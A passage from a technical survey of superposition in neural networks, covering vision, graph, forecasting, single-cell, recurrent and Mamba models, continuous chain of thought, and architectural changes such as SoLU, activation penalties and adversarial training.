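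Some of its neurons respond very selectively to one feature. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes ten neurons in one early layer that each respond to curves in a particular orientation. To check one of them, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. Images with full or imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of its average activation, and many of the others contained faint curves that the labelling had missed. The researchers concluded that any second function would have to be rare. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that setting weights by hand, using the curve-detection method found in the trained network, produced neurons that behaved much like the trained ones.

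The same network has polysemantic neurons, including one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues also followed the car feature across two layers. In the earlier layer, a single neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two don't appear together. Olah and colleagues think the network benefits from this mixing, because the earlier layer had already separated cars from dogs. But accidents of initialisation can also put two features on one neuron, whatever the previous layer did, and nobody has counted the features in either layer.

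Even the ten curve neurons leave gaps between their preferred orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers and found latents that fill several of these gaps. Some of the missing curves seem to be in "double curve" neurons, which respond to two very different orientations. The autoencoder split one such neuron mainly into three latents, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the combined latent became weaker and the separate ones stronger, which suggests that the combined one was an artefact of the autoencoder. Gorton calls this an early report and gives examples rather than a systematic count.

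A network's architecture affects where its features are represented. InceptionV1 divides many of its layers into branches with different filter sizes. An autoencoder trained on a whole layer showed features spread across branches, although Gorton had at first expected each to stay within one. Curve features were among the most concentrated, with up to about 80 percent of their weight on one branch, but many other features probably extend over several. Examining one branch at a time will miss some of these.

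The additional curve detectors may not be additional features. Orientation is continuous, and the sine and cosine of the angle are enough to specify it. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) replaces single directions with blocks, small subspaces that can each hold a feature with several dimensions. One block stayed active for every orientation and reconstructed the whole family of curves. It also contained a component that repeats every 180 degrees, which explains why some curve neurons respond equally to opposite orientations. If this is right, the ten neurons and Gorton's latents are overlapping readings of one feature. Finding more of them would then not raise the number of features, though the cars and dogs would still need another explanation.

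### Overlapping concepts in graph networks

A graph network processes nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In each layer, every node updates its vector using its neighbours' vectors. A pooling step then combines the nodes' vectors into one vector for the whole graph, for example by taking the average or the maximum of each coordinate.

Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, trained three common types of graph network on artificial graphs. In one task, each graph was a chain of 20 nodes. Each node had one of 16 types, or no type a tenth of the time, and the network had to report every type that two adjacent nodes shared. Each type occurs on adjacent nodes in only about 6 percent of graphs, which is rare enough for superposition by the standards of the toy models.

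As the last layer became wider, the overlap between concept directions fell, rose at around 16 dimensions, and then fell again. Pertl and colleagues suggest that near this width the networks used extra dimensions to form new concept directions instead of separating the existing ones. In wide networks, the directions measured after pooling were almost as well separated as geometry allows. The directions measured at single nodes often overlapped at least as much as random ones.

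In another task, the networks had to recognise graphs that contained both a triangle and a hexagon, or both a square and a pentagon. The layers had 16 dimensions for these four shapes. Pertl and colleagues recorded how often the directions of at least two shapes nearly coincided, with a cosine above 0.9 or below −0.9:

| Type of network | Single nodes, average pooling | Single nodes, maximum pooling | Whole graph, average pooling | Whole graph, maximum pooling |
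|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 88% | 79% | 45% | 20% |
| GIN | 44% | 41% | 1% | 9% |
| GAT | 64% | 63% | 10% | 12% |

Pertl and colleagues attribute this overlap to the way graph networks detect cycles, by passing information along short closed walks. Cycles of similar length share many of these walks, so the directions for triangles and squares, for instance, are similar. A shortage of dimensions can't explain the overlap, and with only four features it isn't superposition in the sense used here.

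Maximum pooling should discourage such overlap because it keeps only the largest activation, and a single maximum can't show that two shapes are both present. The table supports this clearly only for GCN. For the other two types, the differences at single nodes are small enough to be due to chance, and near-coincidence became more common after pooling.

The chain task, where Pertl and colleagues gradually varied the pooling from an average towards a maximum, gives better evidence. Moving the last exchange between neighbours closer to a maximum reliably reduced the number of concepts per dimension at single nodes. Doing the same for pooling over the whole graph also reduced it when the layer had 22 dimensions for the 16 concepts, but the effect largely disappeared with 10 dimensions. This change can therefore reduce avoidable overlap, but it can't make up for missing dimensions.

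Training can also leave a network using fewer dimensions than its design allows. In some runs, the graph vectors occupied fewer dimensions than the network had learned concepts, although the layer had 16 dimensions. One cause is the final ReLU, which can set a coordinate to zero for every graph. Replacing it with a leaky ReLU, which lets a fraction of each negative value through, made this much less common. Another cause is that the loss is lower when concept directions are more than 90 degrees apart. Moving one concept into an unused dimension brings it closer to a right angle with the others, which at first raises the loss. Like the autoencoders with colliding features, these networks put features in superposition while leaving dimensions unused.

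These results come from artificial data and concern concepts that the researchers chose. Shi and colleagues point out that the study includes no interventions, so it doesn't show that the networks use the measured directions.

### A forecasting transformer that seems to do without

*Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) offers a counterexample from forecasting. It studies PatchTST, a transformer that cuts a series of measurements into short overlapping patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Yıldırım used a version with one layer, a residual stream of 16 to 128 dimensions, and an MLP with twice as many neurons as dimensions. On eight standard benchmarks, including weather, traffic and electricity use, with four forecast lengths each, its errors were broadly comparable to those of a published three-layer version, though 16 percent higher in the worst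 case.

Yıldırım trained sparse autoencoders on the MLP's activations, with 0.5, 1 or 4 times as many latents as neurons. The model then made its forecasts from the reconstructed activations. If the layer held many features in superposition, the largest autoencoder should have preserved the forecasts much better than the smallest, but their forecast errors differed by only 0.214 percent on average. Multiplying any of the ten most active latents by five barely changed the forecasts.

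Yıldırım attributes this to the data containing fewer features than the network has dimensions, which would fit with simple linear models doing about as well on these benchmarks.

The evidence is strongest where the MLP matters most. Setting its activations to zero raised the error of the shortest electricity forecasts by 131 percent. Replacing them with reconstructions from the smallest dictionary, which had half as many latents as the MLP had neurons, raised it by only 3.3 percent, compared with 2.9 percent for the largest. The smallest dictionary therefore preserved nearly all of the layer's contribution. Many of the other settings provide little evidence either way. Across all 32, removing the MLP's contribution raised the error by a median of 5.8 percent, and in three it lowered the error. Where the MLP contributes so little, a poor reconstruction could do little damage, and changing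 a single latent could do even less.

Other measurements fit the conclusion less well. The abstract reports that large parts of the bigger dictionaries stayed inactive, but this happened only in the three longer traffic forecasts, where 55 to 66 percent of the latents never fired. On the other seven benchmarks, at most 7 percent stayed inactive. The largest dictionary also reconstructed the activations more accurately than the smallest in every setting, in one case with about half the error. Yıldırım argues that the additional structure doesn't matter for the forecast. That may be right, but a layer can hold features in superposition even if its output hardly uses them. Many more latents fired under a weaker sparsity penalty, but the paper doesn't report how the forecasts changed.

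A single model can show that a task doesn't require superposition, provided the model really does without it. Yıldırım examined only the MLP, treating it as informative because it is the network's widest part, where the pressure towards superposition should be weakest. For the same reason, finding none there reveals little about the residual stream, which is half as wide and also carries the output of attention. The experiment is good evidence that one layer of a small forecaster can work without much superposition, but not that the whole network does.

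Larger forecasting models may also differ from PatchTST. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Chronos-T5-Large, a general forecasting model with 710 million parameters, and ablated 392 latents one at a time. Every ablation made the forecasts worse, so the weak effects in PatchTST don't extend to all forecasting transformers. This doesn't measure superposition either, since a feature can be important whether or not it shares its dimensions with others.

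### Many latents in single-cell models

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells each. They treat genes roughly as language models treat words. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, found 82,525 active latents across 18 layers of Geneformer, whose residual stream has 1,152 dimensions. Kendiukhov describes this as more than 70 features per dimension, but that figure divides the total for all 18 layers by the width of one. Kendiukhov set the dictionary size for each layer at 4,608 latents, or four per dimension.

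Kendiukhov also cites, as evidence of superposition, the 99.8 percent of latents that don't align with any of the 50 main axes of variation in their layer. A network without superposition would give a similar result. If it had 1,152 features at right angles, each axis could align with at most two of them by the study's threshold, so more than 90 percent would align with none. Superposition is plausible in these models, since cells involve thousands of genes and many specialised processes, but this test can't establish it.

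About half of Geneformer's latents matched entries in biological databases. In one layer, Kendiukhov zeroed 50 well-matched latents one at a time, which typically disrupted predictions for the associated genes 2.4 times as much as predictions for other genes. But in data from experiments that suppress one gene at a time, only 3 of 48 regulatory genes produced changes specific to latents associated with their known targets. Training the autoencoder on more kinds of tissue raised this to 5. The database of known targets is incomplete, but the latents seem mostly to reflect which genes are active together, not which genes control which. A network can store correlations in overlapping directions as easily as causal relationships, so this isn't evidence against superposition.

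### Data or architecture

Architecture alone doesn't determine whether a network uses superposition. PatchTST and large language models are all transformers, but the evidence for superposition is weak in PatchTST and strong in language models. The tiny transformers that reverse or sort short sequences also seemed not to use superposition. The toy-model conditions predict this pattern, because forecasting benchmarks and sorting tasks probably involve few features, while language involves a huge number of rare ones.

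Rarity alone doesn't explain the clean neurons in InceptionV1, though. The curve neuron that Cammarata labelled fires in 11 percent of cases, which is rare enough for equally important features to share a dimension in the two-feature autoencoder. Importance may explain more, because later neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes all build on the curve detectors, and small networks tend to give their most important features their own neurons. This could partly explain why clean neurons are common in some models and very rare in others, a question Elhage and colleagues raised in 2022. To test this, researchers would have to measure how much each feature contributes to InceptionV1's performance.

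Architecture still affects the details. On the same graphs with average pooling, GCN produced directions that nearly coincided at single nodes twice as often as GIN did.

The comparison between transformers is also far from controlled, because PatchTST is thousands of times smaller than a large language model and the studies used different measurements. Shi and colleagues found no trained network for which anyone has reported the number of readable features per dimension using a stated list of features, a fixed tolerance and a fixed type of decoder. Yıldırım suggests a more informative comparison with transformers trained on richer series, such as brain recordings made before epileptic seizures, which may develop superposition. If PatchTST developed superposition on such data with the same width and training method, the difference would have to come from the data.

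## Recurrent models and models that reason in hidden vectors

A transformer keeps separate vectors for every token it has processed, so its memory grows with the length of the text. A recurrent network keeps its memory in a fixed-size state that it updates at every step. State-space models are recurrent networks in which the new state depends linearly on the old one. The best-known family, Mamba, predicts text about as well as transformers of similar size and needs less computation on long inputs, so people often name it as a possible successor. Another proposal keeps the transformer but has it pass hidden vectors from step to step instead of writing out its reasoning. In both cases, one vector may have to hold much more than the features of the current token.

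### Features with an age

Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, extended the toy autoencoder to recurrent networks. In their delay task, the network receives an input xₜ at each step t and has to output the input from τ steps earlier. If τ is 3, three more inputs arrive before the first one is due. With a linear update, the state is

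hₜ = xₜw₀ + xₜ₋₁w₁ + xₜ₋₂w₂ + …

An input enters the state along a direction w₀. Every step multiplies the state by the same matrix, which turns w₀ into w₁, then w₂, and so on, so a feature's direction changes with each step after it enters. Sharma and colleagues use the term "temporal superposition" for cases where remembering features for longer requires the state to hold more of these directions than it has dimensions.

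To output d features after a delay of τ, the network has to hold each feature at every age from 0 to τ, for a total of d(τ + 1) feature-age pairs. For example, 20 features with a delay of 9 make 200 pairs. With no delay, there are d pairs, and the task is the same as the static autoencoder's.

The directions can interfere in two ways. Projection interference occurs when an input of the wrong age has a component along the readout direction v, so part of it appears in the output too early or too late. Composition interference occurs when several active inputs add up to resemble a different input. For example, inputs of ages 1 and 3 can add up to roughly the direction of age 2, even though no input arrived two steps ago.

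For a linear network with one feature, the expected loss at each step contains a term for each kind:

projection: pν Σ (v · wₛ)²

composition: p²μ² Σ (v · wₛ)(v · wᵣ)

The first sum runs over all ages s except τ, and the second over all ordered pairs of different ages s and r. The feature is active with probability p at each step, and μ and ν are the averages of its value and squared value when it is active. The composition term depends on p² because it requires two active inputs. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, its coefficient is 0.75p times that of the projection term, so it hardly matters for rare features. The composition term can also be negative, which rewards directions that point opposite ways along the readout.

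In two dimensions, the best linear network arranges the directions in a spiral. Each step rotates the state and shrinks it a little, so the network gradually forgets old inputs. During training, all the directions first line up with the readout and then separate in order of age.

Adding a ReLU to the output changes the best arrangement. Directions that point away from the readout give negative readings, which the ReLU removes, so half of the plane is free of projection interference and can hold inputs until they are due to be output. When features are rare, the directions turn about 270 degrees between arrival and output, passing through the whole free half. When features are common, they turn only about 90 degrees. Sharma and colleagues suspect the turn is smaller because an input stored in the free half can cancel the one that is due, leaving an output of zero. The switch between the two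 arrangements is abrupt.

These networks still have a linear update, as state-space models do, so their directions have to follow a spiral. Networks that also have a ReLU in the update can place all waiting inputs in the free half, and can forget an input immediately by moving it to negative values, which the next ReLU sets to zero.

### Longer memory, fewer features

Sharma and colleagues then gave five features of unequal importance to networks with a two-dimensional state and increased the delay. The last two columns of this table follow from the number of features the networks kept.

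| Delay τ | Features kept | Pairs the network held | Pairs needed for all five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 30 |

The networks either kept a feature at every age or dropped it, because remembering an input for only part of the delay doesn't lower the loss. With a longer delay, they mostly kept fewer features instead of packing more directions into the plane. The number of pairs stayed between four and six, or two to three per dimension.

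The compressed sensing limit on packing helps explain this. The number of features that fit into each dimension depends on how rare each one is. A longer delay adds more pairs, each active with the same probability p, so the network needs more directions but can't fit more of them into each dimension.

Gradient descent doesn't reach these arrangements reliably. Shi and colleagues point out that only about 8 to 54 percent of the trained networks in these experiments had the geometries that Sharma and colleagues describe. In a larger test, with 75 features, a delay of 2 and 100 dimensions, the networks had to handle 225 pairs, more than twice their number of dimensions. The best of these networks followed the predicted pattern.

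The delay task also requires the network to track exactly how old each input is, which many tasks don't. Sharma and colleagues cite work in which recurrent networks trained with random delays settled into steady patterns of activity instead of rotating ones. A network that only has to record that something happened can use the same direction for a feature regardless of the input's age, so it needs d directions instead of d(τ + 1).

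Some larger networks do keep track of age. In *Geometry of Naturalistic Object Representations in Recurrent Neural Network Models*, Lei and colleagues found that networks trained on working-memory tasks kept recent objects in separate subspaces ordered by time. The directions for an object's features were also further from right angles, and so overlapped more, in memory than in the network's visual input. This overlap doesn't show that features outnumbered dimensions.

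The same problem arises in *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), an earlier paper that describes variables "in superposition" within a recurrent state and gives a method for finding a basis that separates them. A basis cannot have more directions than the space has dimensions, so if one basis separates all the variables, the neurons may be polysemantic without superposition.

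### What sparse autoencoders find in Mamba

A Mamba language model has a residual stream, as a transformer does, and each layer also has its own recurrent state. Superposition could occur in either place, but most studies have examined only the residual stream or other vectors that the layers output.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Mamba-130M with the transformer Pythia-160M. Both have a residual stream of 768 dimensions and were trained on the same text. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 24,576 latents after every layer of each model. For each Pythia latent, they then found the Mamba latent whose activity correlated most closely with its own over a million tokens.

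The best matches had an average correlation of 0.74. The average was 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds, and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore made little more difference than changing the seed. The comparison slightly favours Mamba, which has twice as many layers and so twice as many latents to choose from. Single neurons in the two models hardly matched. The researchers repeated the experiment with RWKV, another recurrent language model, and reached the same conclusion.

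If Pythia's residual stream holds many features in superposition, Mamba's probably does too, because it represents much the same features in the same number of dimensions. This evidence is indirect, though. Wang and colleagues chose the number of latents, and the features that matched most closely were mostly simple ones, such as single tokens or punctuation marks.

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, looked for effects of the fixed state by comparing Mamba-130M with Pythia-70M. They classed 99.98 percent of Mamba's latents as aligned with a Pythia latent, but the evidence for alignment is weaker than that figure suggests. They scored each pair by dividing the number of tokens on which both latents fire by the number on which at least one does, and no pair scored above 0.41. They chose the cutoff for "aligned",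 0.35, after seeing the scores, and had no baseline of random pairs.

Nagaraj and colleagues also describe a "junk drawer" latent in Mamba that fires on times in tables, slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and some capital letters. The closest Pythia latent fires only on line breaks after times in tables. They suggest that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine unrelated features. But this is only one pair of latents, and Mamba's dictionary had 16 latents per dimension, compared with 64 for Pythia. A smaller dictionary can produce mixed latents regardless of how the model represents features.

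*Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) withdraws an earlier finding that features in a small Mamba model for financial data went from polysemantic in one layer to monosemantic in a later one. That finding had depended on leaked data, an extra training signal and arbitrary thresholds. With these problems fixed, features were almost equally polysemantic in every layer.

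### Whether anyone has studied superposition in Mamba at scale

In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues found no study of superposition at scale in selective state-space language models such as Mamba. This still seems right, although there is some smaller or less direct work.

The closest work is *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, by Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026). In an appendix, they report an interference score of 0.58 for Mamba-130M and describe it as mild superposition. But their autoencoder compresses 768 dimensions into 230, and they then describe the result with 512 components. Because there are fewer components than the original 768 dimensions, this method can't show that features outnumber dimensions.

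They also disabled parts of each model related to factual knowledge. This made Mamba worse at predicting the answer for all nine kinds of fact they list, but GPT-2 worse for only two. They conclude that Mamba stores facts in relatively few, overlapping subspaces. The result is good evidence that the storage is concentrated, but concentrated storage needn't involve overlapping features.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of autoencoders from the Qwen team, covers much larger models, including some from the Qwen3.5 series, which combines recurrent layers with ordinary attention. The largest dictionaries have 64 latents for each dimension of the residual stream, and almost all of the autoencoders had very few latents that never fired. The team used the autoencoders to steer and evaluate models, but didn't test for superposition or examine the recurrent state.

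Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, did examine the state itself, in the recurrent layers of Qwen3.5. There the state is a matrix. Each token adds the product of two vectors to it, a key k and a value v, and later tokens read the matrix with a query q. Leaving out the layer's ways of forgetting, a query returns

(q · k₁)v₁ + (q · k₂)v₂ + …

If all the keys are at right angles, a query equal to one of them returns only that key's value. In the smallest model Young studied, keys have 128 dimensions, so some keys must overlap once the matrix has received more than 128 tokens. The layer limits the resulting interference by using a gate to shrink old contents and, before each write, removing part of what the matrix already holds under the new key.

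Young trained an autoencoder whose latents are matrices of the same form as these writes. In 92.4 percent of the tested positions, replacing one of the model's own writes with a latent changed the final predictions less than deleting the write did. In Mamba-2-370M, the figure was 88.1 percent. In one part of a larger Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, the replacements did no better than chance.

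These tests show that the latents can replace parts of the state, but not that the state holds more features than dimensions. Young takes the overlap between features from theory and doesn't measure it. Of the 2,048 latents in the main dictionary, 316 fired on held-out text, far fewer than the matrix's 16,384 entries. The latents are also unreliable for counting features, since fewer than 1 percent had a close match when Young retrained the autoencoder from another seed.

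### Does a fixed state increase the pressure to pack?

Sharma and colleagues expect recurrence and memory to make superposition in language models worse. A longer text contains more to remember, but a recurrent state stays the same size. A transformer can keep what it needs from each token in separate vectors, so features from different parts of a text don't have to share one state.

This probably increases the demand for directions, but it's less clear that it leads to denser packing. In the delay task, the networks mostly dropped features when they had to remember for longer. Mamba's update also depends on the input, so the model can learn to discard whatever it is unlikely to need. Sunku Mohan and colleagues note that Mamba often does poorly at retrieving details from long contexts, as one would expect if it forgets them.

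The sparsity of features in the state also matters. A feature such as the text being in French stays active for thousands of tokens once the model has detected it. If the state holds many such features, more are active at once than in the vector for a single token, so sharing dimensions causes more errors. A fixed-size state could then have more features to store than a transformer's residual stream, yet represent fewer per dimension.

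Enlarging the state is one way to remove the pressure toward superposition. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes a design with a separate block of dimensions for each time step. New input enters the top block, and every step moves the older blocks down by one, so inputs of different ages don't have to share dimensions. But the state then needs a block for every step it has to remember, so it loses the fixed size that made recurrence attractive. With 768 dimensions per block, a text of 10,000 tokens would need 7.7 million dimensions.

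To settle the question for language models, researchers would have to count the features that one fixed type of decoder can read from the state as the text gets longer. The model is forgetting if the count levels off while the text keeps introducing new facts, and packing if the count keeps rising well past the number of dimensions. None of the studies of Mamba and Qwen described here made this measurement.

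### Several search paths in one vector

A language model that reasons in text chooses one token at each step and uses it as input to the next. In a continuous chain of thought, the model instead feeds its final hidden vector directly into the next step. This vector can represent several possible continuations at once, so the model doesn't have to commit to one.

Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, analysed this with a search problem. The model receives a list of one-way connections between nodes, a starting node and two candidates, and must decide which candidate is reachable from the start. Suppose A leads to B and C, B leads to D, and C leads to E. A model reasoning in text might follow A to B to D, find neither candidate, and have to go back. With hidden vectors, the first step can produce a sum of the directions for B and C, and the second can add those for D and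 E, so each step extends every path at once.

Zhu and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that solves the problem this way in D steps, where D is the diameter of the graph, roughly the length of the longest shortest path between any two nodes. The best known result for fixed-depth transformers that reason in discrete tokens uses on the order of n² steps for a graph with n nodes. For a graph with 100 nodes and a diameter of 10, that is 10 steps compared with on the order of 10,000. The true gap may be smaller, because nobody had proved that discrete reasoning needs that many steps.

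Their experiments indicate that training finds a solution like the constructed one. This is surprising because each training example showed only one path. Zhu and colleagues did not explain why the networks learn to explore several paths, and *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) studies how training on the same problem produces this behaviour.

Here, "superposition" instead means that several items are active in one vector at the same time, as in the older "superposition catastrophe" that Bowers and colleagues used to explain selective units in recurrent networks. This doesn't require more features than dimensions. If a model has 768 dimensions and the graph has 100 nodes, every node can have a direction at right angles to all the others. If 30 of those directions are added together, a linear readout can still recover each node exactly. Conversely, a network can represent thousands of features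 in a few hundred dimensions even if only one is ever active at a time.

Packing features into overlapping directions can also interfere with holding many search paths in one vector. Packing works because few features are active at once, but a vector that holds many search paths has many active features by design. If node directions overlap, the sum for several nodes can resemble a node that the search hasn't reached, and the next step may then follow connections from the wrong node. With random directions, the width needed to read back k active features on typical inputs grows roughly in proportion to k, so holding 50 nodes at once would take about ten times the width needed for 5. A model that reasons this way should therefore benefit from keeping the directions it searches over well separated, even if it packs its other features tightly.

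## Activation functions and penalties meant to separate features

Even if training rewards superposition, a small change to the network or its training, such as a different activation function or an extra term in the loss, might discourage it. Researchers have tried several such changes since 2022. Some made neurons easier to interpret, but none produced a competitive language model in which each neuron represents one feature.

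### The softmax linear unit

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in the MLP layers of transformers. The usual choice, GELU, is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x), so each neuron's output depends only on its own input. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, replaces the sigmoid with a softmax:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

SoLU multiplies each neuron's input xᵢ by its softmax, exp(xᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(xⱼ), where x is the vector of inputs to all the neurons in the layer. These factors add up to 1, so large inputs suppress small ones. For example, SoLU turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0).

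The competition favours features that have their own neuron, because a feature spread over many neurons loses most of its strength. For example, the vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. SoLU leaves the first almost unchanged, at about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but shrinks the second to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1.

SoLU alone made neurons seem much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding layer normalisation, which subtracts the average activation and divides by the standard deviation, after the SoLU. Models of up to 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary ones between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size.

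The normalisation also undoes much of the suppression. SoLU turns (4, 4, 0, 0) into about (2, 2, 0, 0), and (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0). After normalisation both become (1, 1, −1, −1), so the next layer receives the same input for the weak pattern as for the strong one. The softmax's denominator scales every neuron equally, so the normalisation cancels it, and the network behaves exactly as if each neuron computed x · exp(x) separately before the normalisation. This function still amplifies large inputs more than small ones, so a weak pattern affects the next layer mainly when no neuron is strongly active.

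### The blinded rating and the hidden features

Some of the researchers rated 660 neurons without knowing which model each came from. The sample included 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes, plus 60 from a model with only the extra normalisation. For each neuron, a rater spent a minute or two on about 20 text snippets that activated it strongly. The rater counted the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category seemed to explain at least 80 percent of the strongest activations.

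| Model | Ordinary | SoLU with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The gain in the smaller models is too large and consistent to be chance, but at 64 layers the difference is only about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the benefit shrank, but suggest that neurons in larger models may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes. The 16-layer model with only the normalisation scored about halfway between the other two 16-layer models, so some of the gain doesn't come from SoLU.

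The rating also covers only strong activations. The researchers suspected that SoLU models have some features that align with neurons and others that remain as small activations until the normalisation enlarges them. To check, one of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. Far more of the weak activations were unrelated to these words after the normalisation than before it. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but other neurons seemed to behave similarly.

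The researchers later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about the rating. A neuron that is monosemantic when strongly active may not be monosemantic in general, especially in a model designed to make its large activations clean. SoLU was still useful because it let them identify neurons in the first MLP layer, where they had made almost no progress before. But someone who looked only at activations before the normalisation could wrongly conclude that they had found all the features.

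The recovery in performance is also some evidence for superposition, because it came with a change that let spread-out features through again. This evidence is only circumstantial, though. The researchers originally added the normalisation to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier, and those effects may also have improved performance.

### Penalising activations

In their toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues describe a simpler way to remove superposition from small autoencoders, which is to add an L1 penalty of strength λ on the hidden activations.

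The penalty works by making less important features too expensive to store. Suppose a feature of importance I has a neuron to itself, with weight w both into and out of it, and that its value is uniform between 0 and 1 when active. Leaving out the bias, the average cost each time the feature is active is

I(1 − w²)²/3 + λw/2

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the penalty. Ignoring the feature gives a loss of I/3. Storing it gives a lower loss for some w only if I is above about 1.4λ, so the penalty removes every feature below that threshold. The threshold doesn't depend on how rarely the feature is active, because the error and the penalty both arise only when it is active. Spreading the feature evenly over four neurons doubles the sum of the absolute values of its weights, which doubles the threshold.

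The penalty removes superposition by reducing the number of features until those that remain have enough room. It doesn't directly prevent features from sharing neurons. In the experiments on incidental polysemanticity, pairs of features continued to share neurons with opposite signs under a similar penalty.

This raises the loss, possibly by a lot, because dropping a rare feature can cause far more error than letting it share a dimension, as in the two-feature autoencoder. Many features in language are extremely rare. For example, Elhage and colleagues mention that language models have information about several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens.

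They also argue that a small reduction in superposition should cost almost nothing. If s is the amount of superposition and training has found the amount s* that minimises the loss L, then the slope of L at s* is zero. Reducing superposition by a small amount δ changes the loss to about

L(s*) + ½L″(s*)δ²

where L″ is the curvature of the loss. A reduction one tenth as large therefore costs only about a hundredth as much.

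The argument assumes that superposition can vary smoothly. In the smallest toy models it can't, because the best arrangement of features changes abruptly from one pattern to another. The assumption is more plausible for a large model, which could drop its least useful features one by one. Even then, the argument supports only a small reduction in superposition, and the harm grows faster than the benefit. It also doesn't establish whether a model with less superposition would be noticeably easier to interpret.

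A result from *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) fits this argument. The paper fine-tuned a language model of 2 billion parameters with a penalty on the overlap between feature directions. The overlap fell steadily as the penalty grew, with no significant loss of accuracy on math word problems. The penalty changes how features overlap but does not necessarily reduce the number of features, and no penalty can remove the overlap entirely if features outnumber dimensions.

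### One active neuron at a time

A more drastic approach is to make activations so sparse that features can't combine. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons could still be polysemantic.

They explain why with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, exactly one of which is present at a time. Each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens otherwise, so its average cross-entropy loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, but its loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

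This result depends on the loss. If the model is instead scored by the squared error of its predicted probabilities, both arrangements have a loss of exactly 0.5. Since language models train on cross-entropy, Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture can't make them fully monosemantic, and turned to sparse autoencoders.

That conclusion is probably too broad. The example has one neuron for four features, and with a neuron for each feature the model could predict every token perfectly. The argument shows that sparse activations don't prevent mixing when neurons are scarce, but architectures with many more neurons might still avoid it.

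Other changes to training have had mixed results. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) found that a penalty encouraging neighbouring neurons to have similar weights concentrated causal circuits but did not make individual neurons more likely to represent a single feature. Bereska and colleagues tested dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, on small networks that compute parities. Dropout cut the number of effective features by up to half but also reduced accuracy. They suggest that the networks stored each feature in several neurons as a safeguard, which left room for fewer features.

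### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network fail. Superposition may make these inputs easier to find. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. Raising one of them by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to the target's reading, but raising all 100 by that amount adds 0.5. Sparse features would almost never be active together in ordinary data, so training puts little pressure on the network to prevent this.

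Elhage and colleagues tested the toy autoencoders with adversarial attacks a tenth of the average input's length, or norm, and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. They then tried to reduce superposition by training on adversarial examples. This worked, but removing superposition completely took attacks with 80 percent of the input's norm, and they didn't pursue the method further.

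Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used weaker attacks, with a norm 10 percent of the input's, on autoencoders with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension without eliminating superposition. In the models they compared, average interference was about twice as high after ordinary training as after adversarial training.

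Elimadi (2026) found in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarially trained networks drop features instead of separating them. In one experiment, 30 of the 100 features had values of up to 6 and the other 70 had values of at most 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 at two of those levels. The setup made this outcome likely, because the attacks had a norm of around 1, about five times the largest value of any of the 70 dropped features. But adversarial training also dropped more features than ordinary training when all features had the same range of values.

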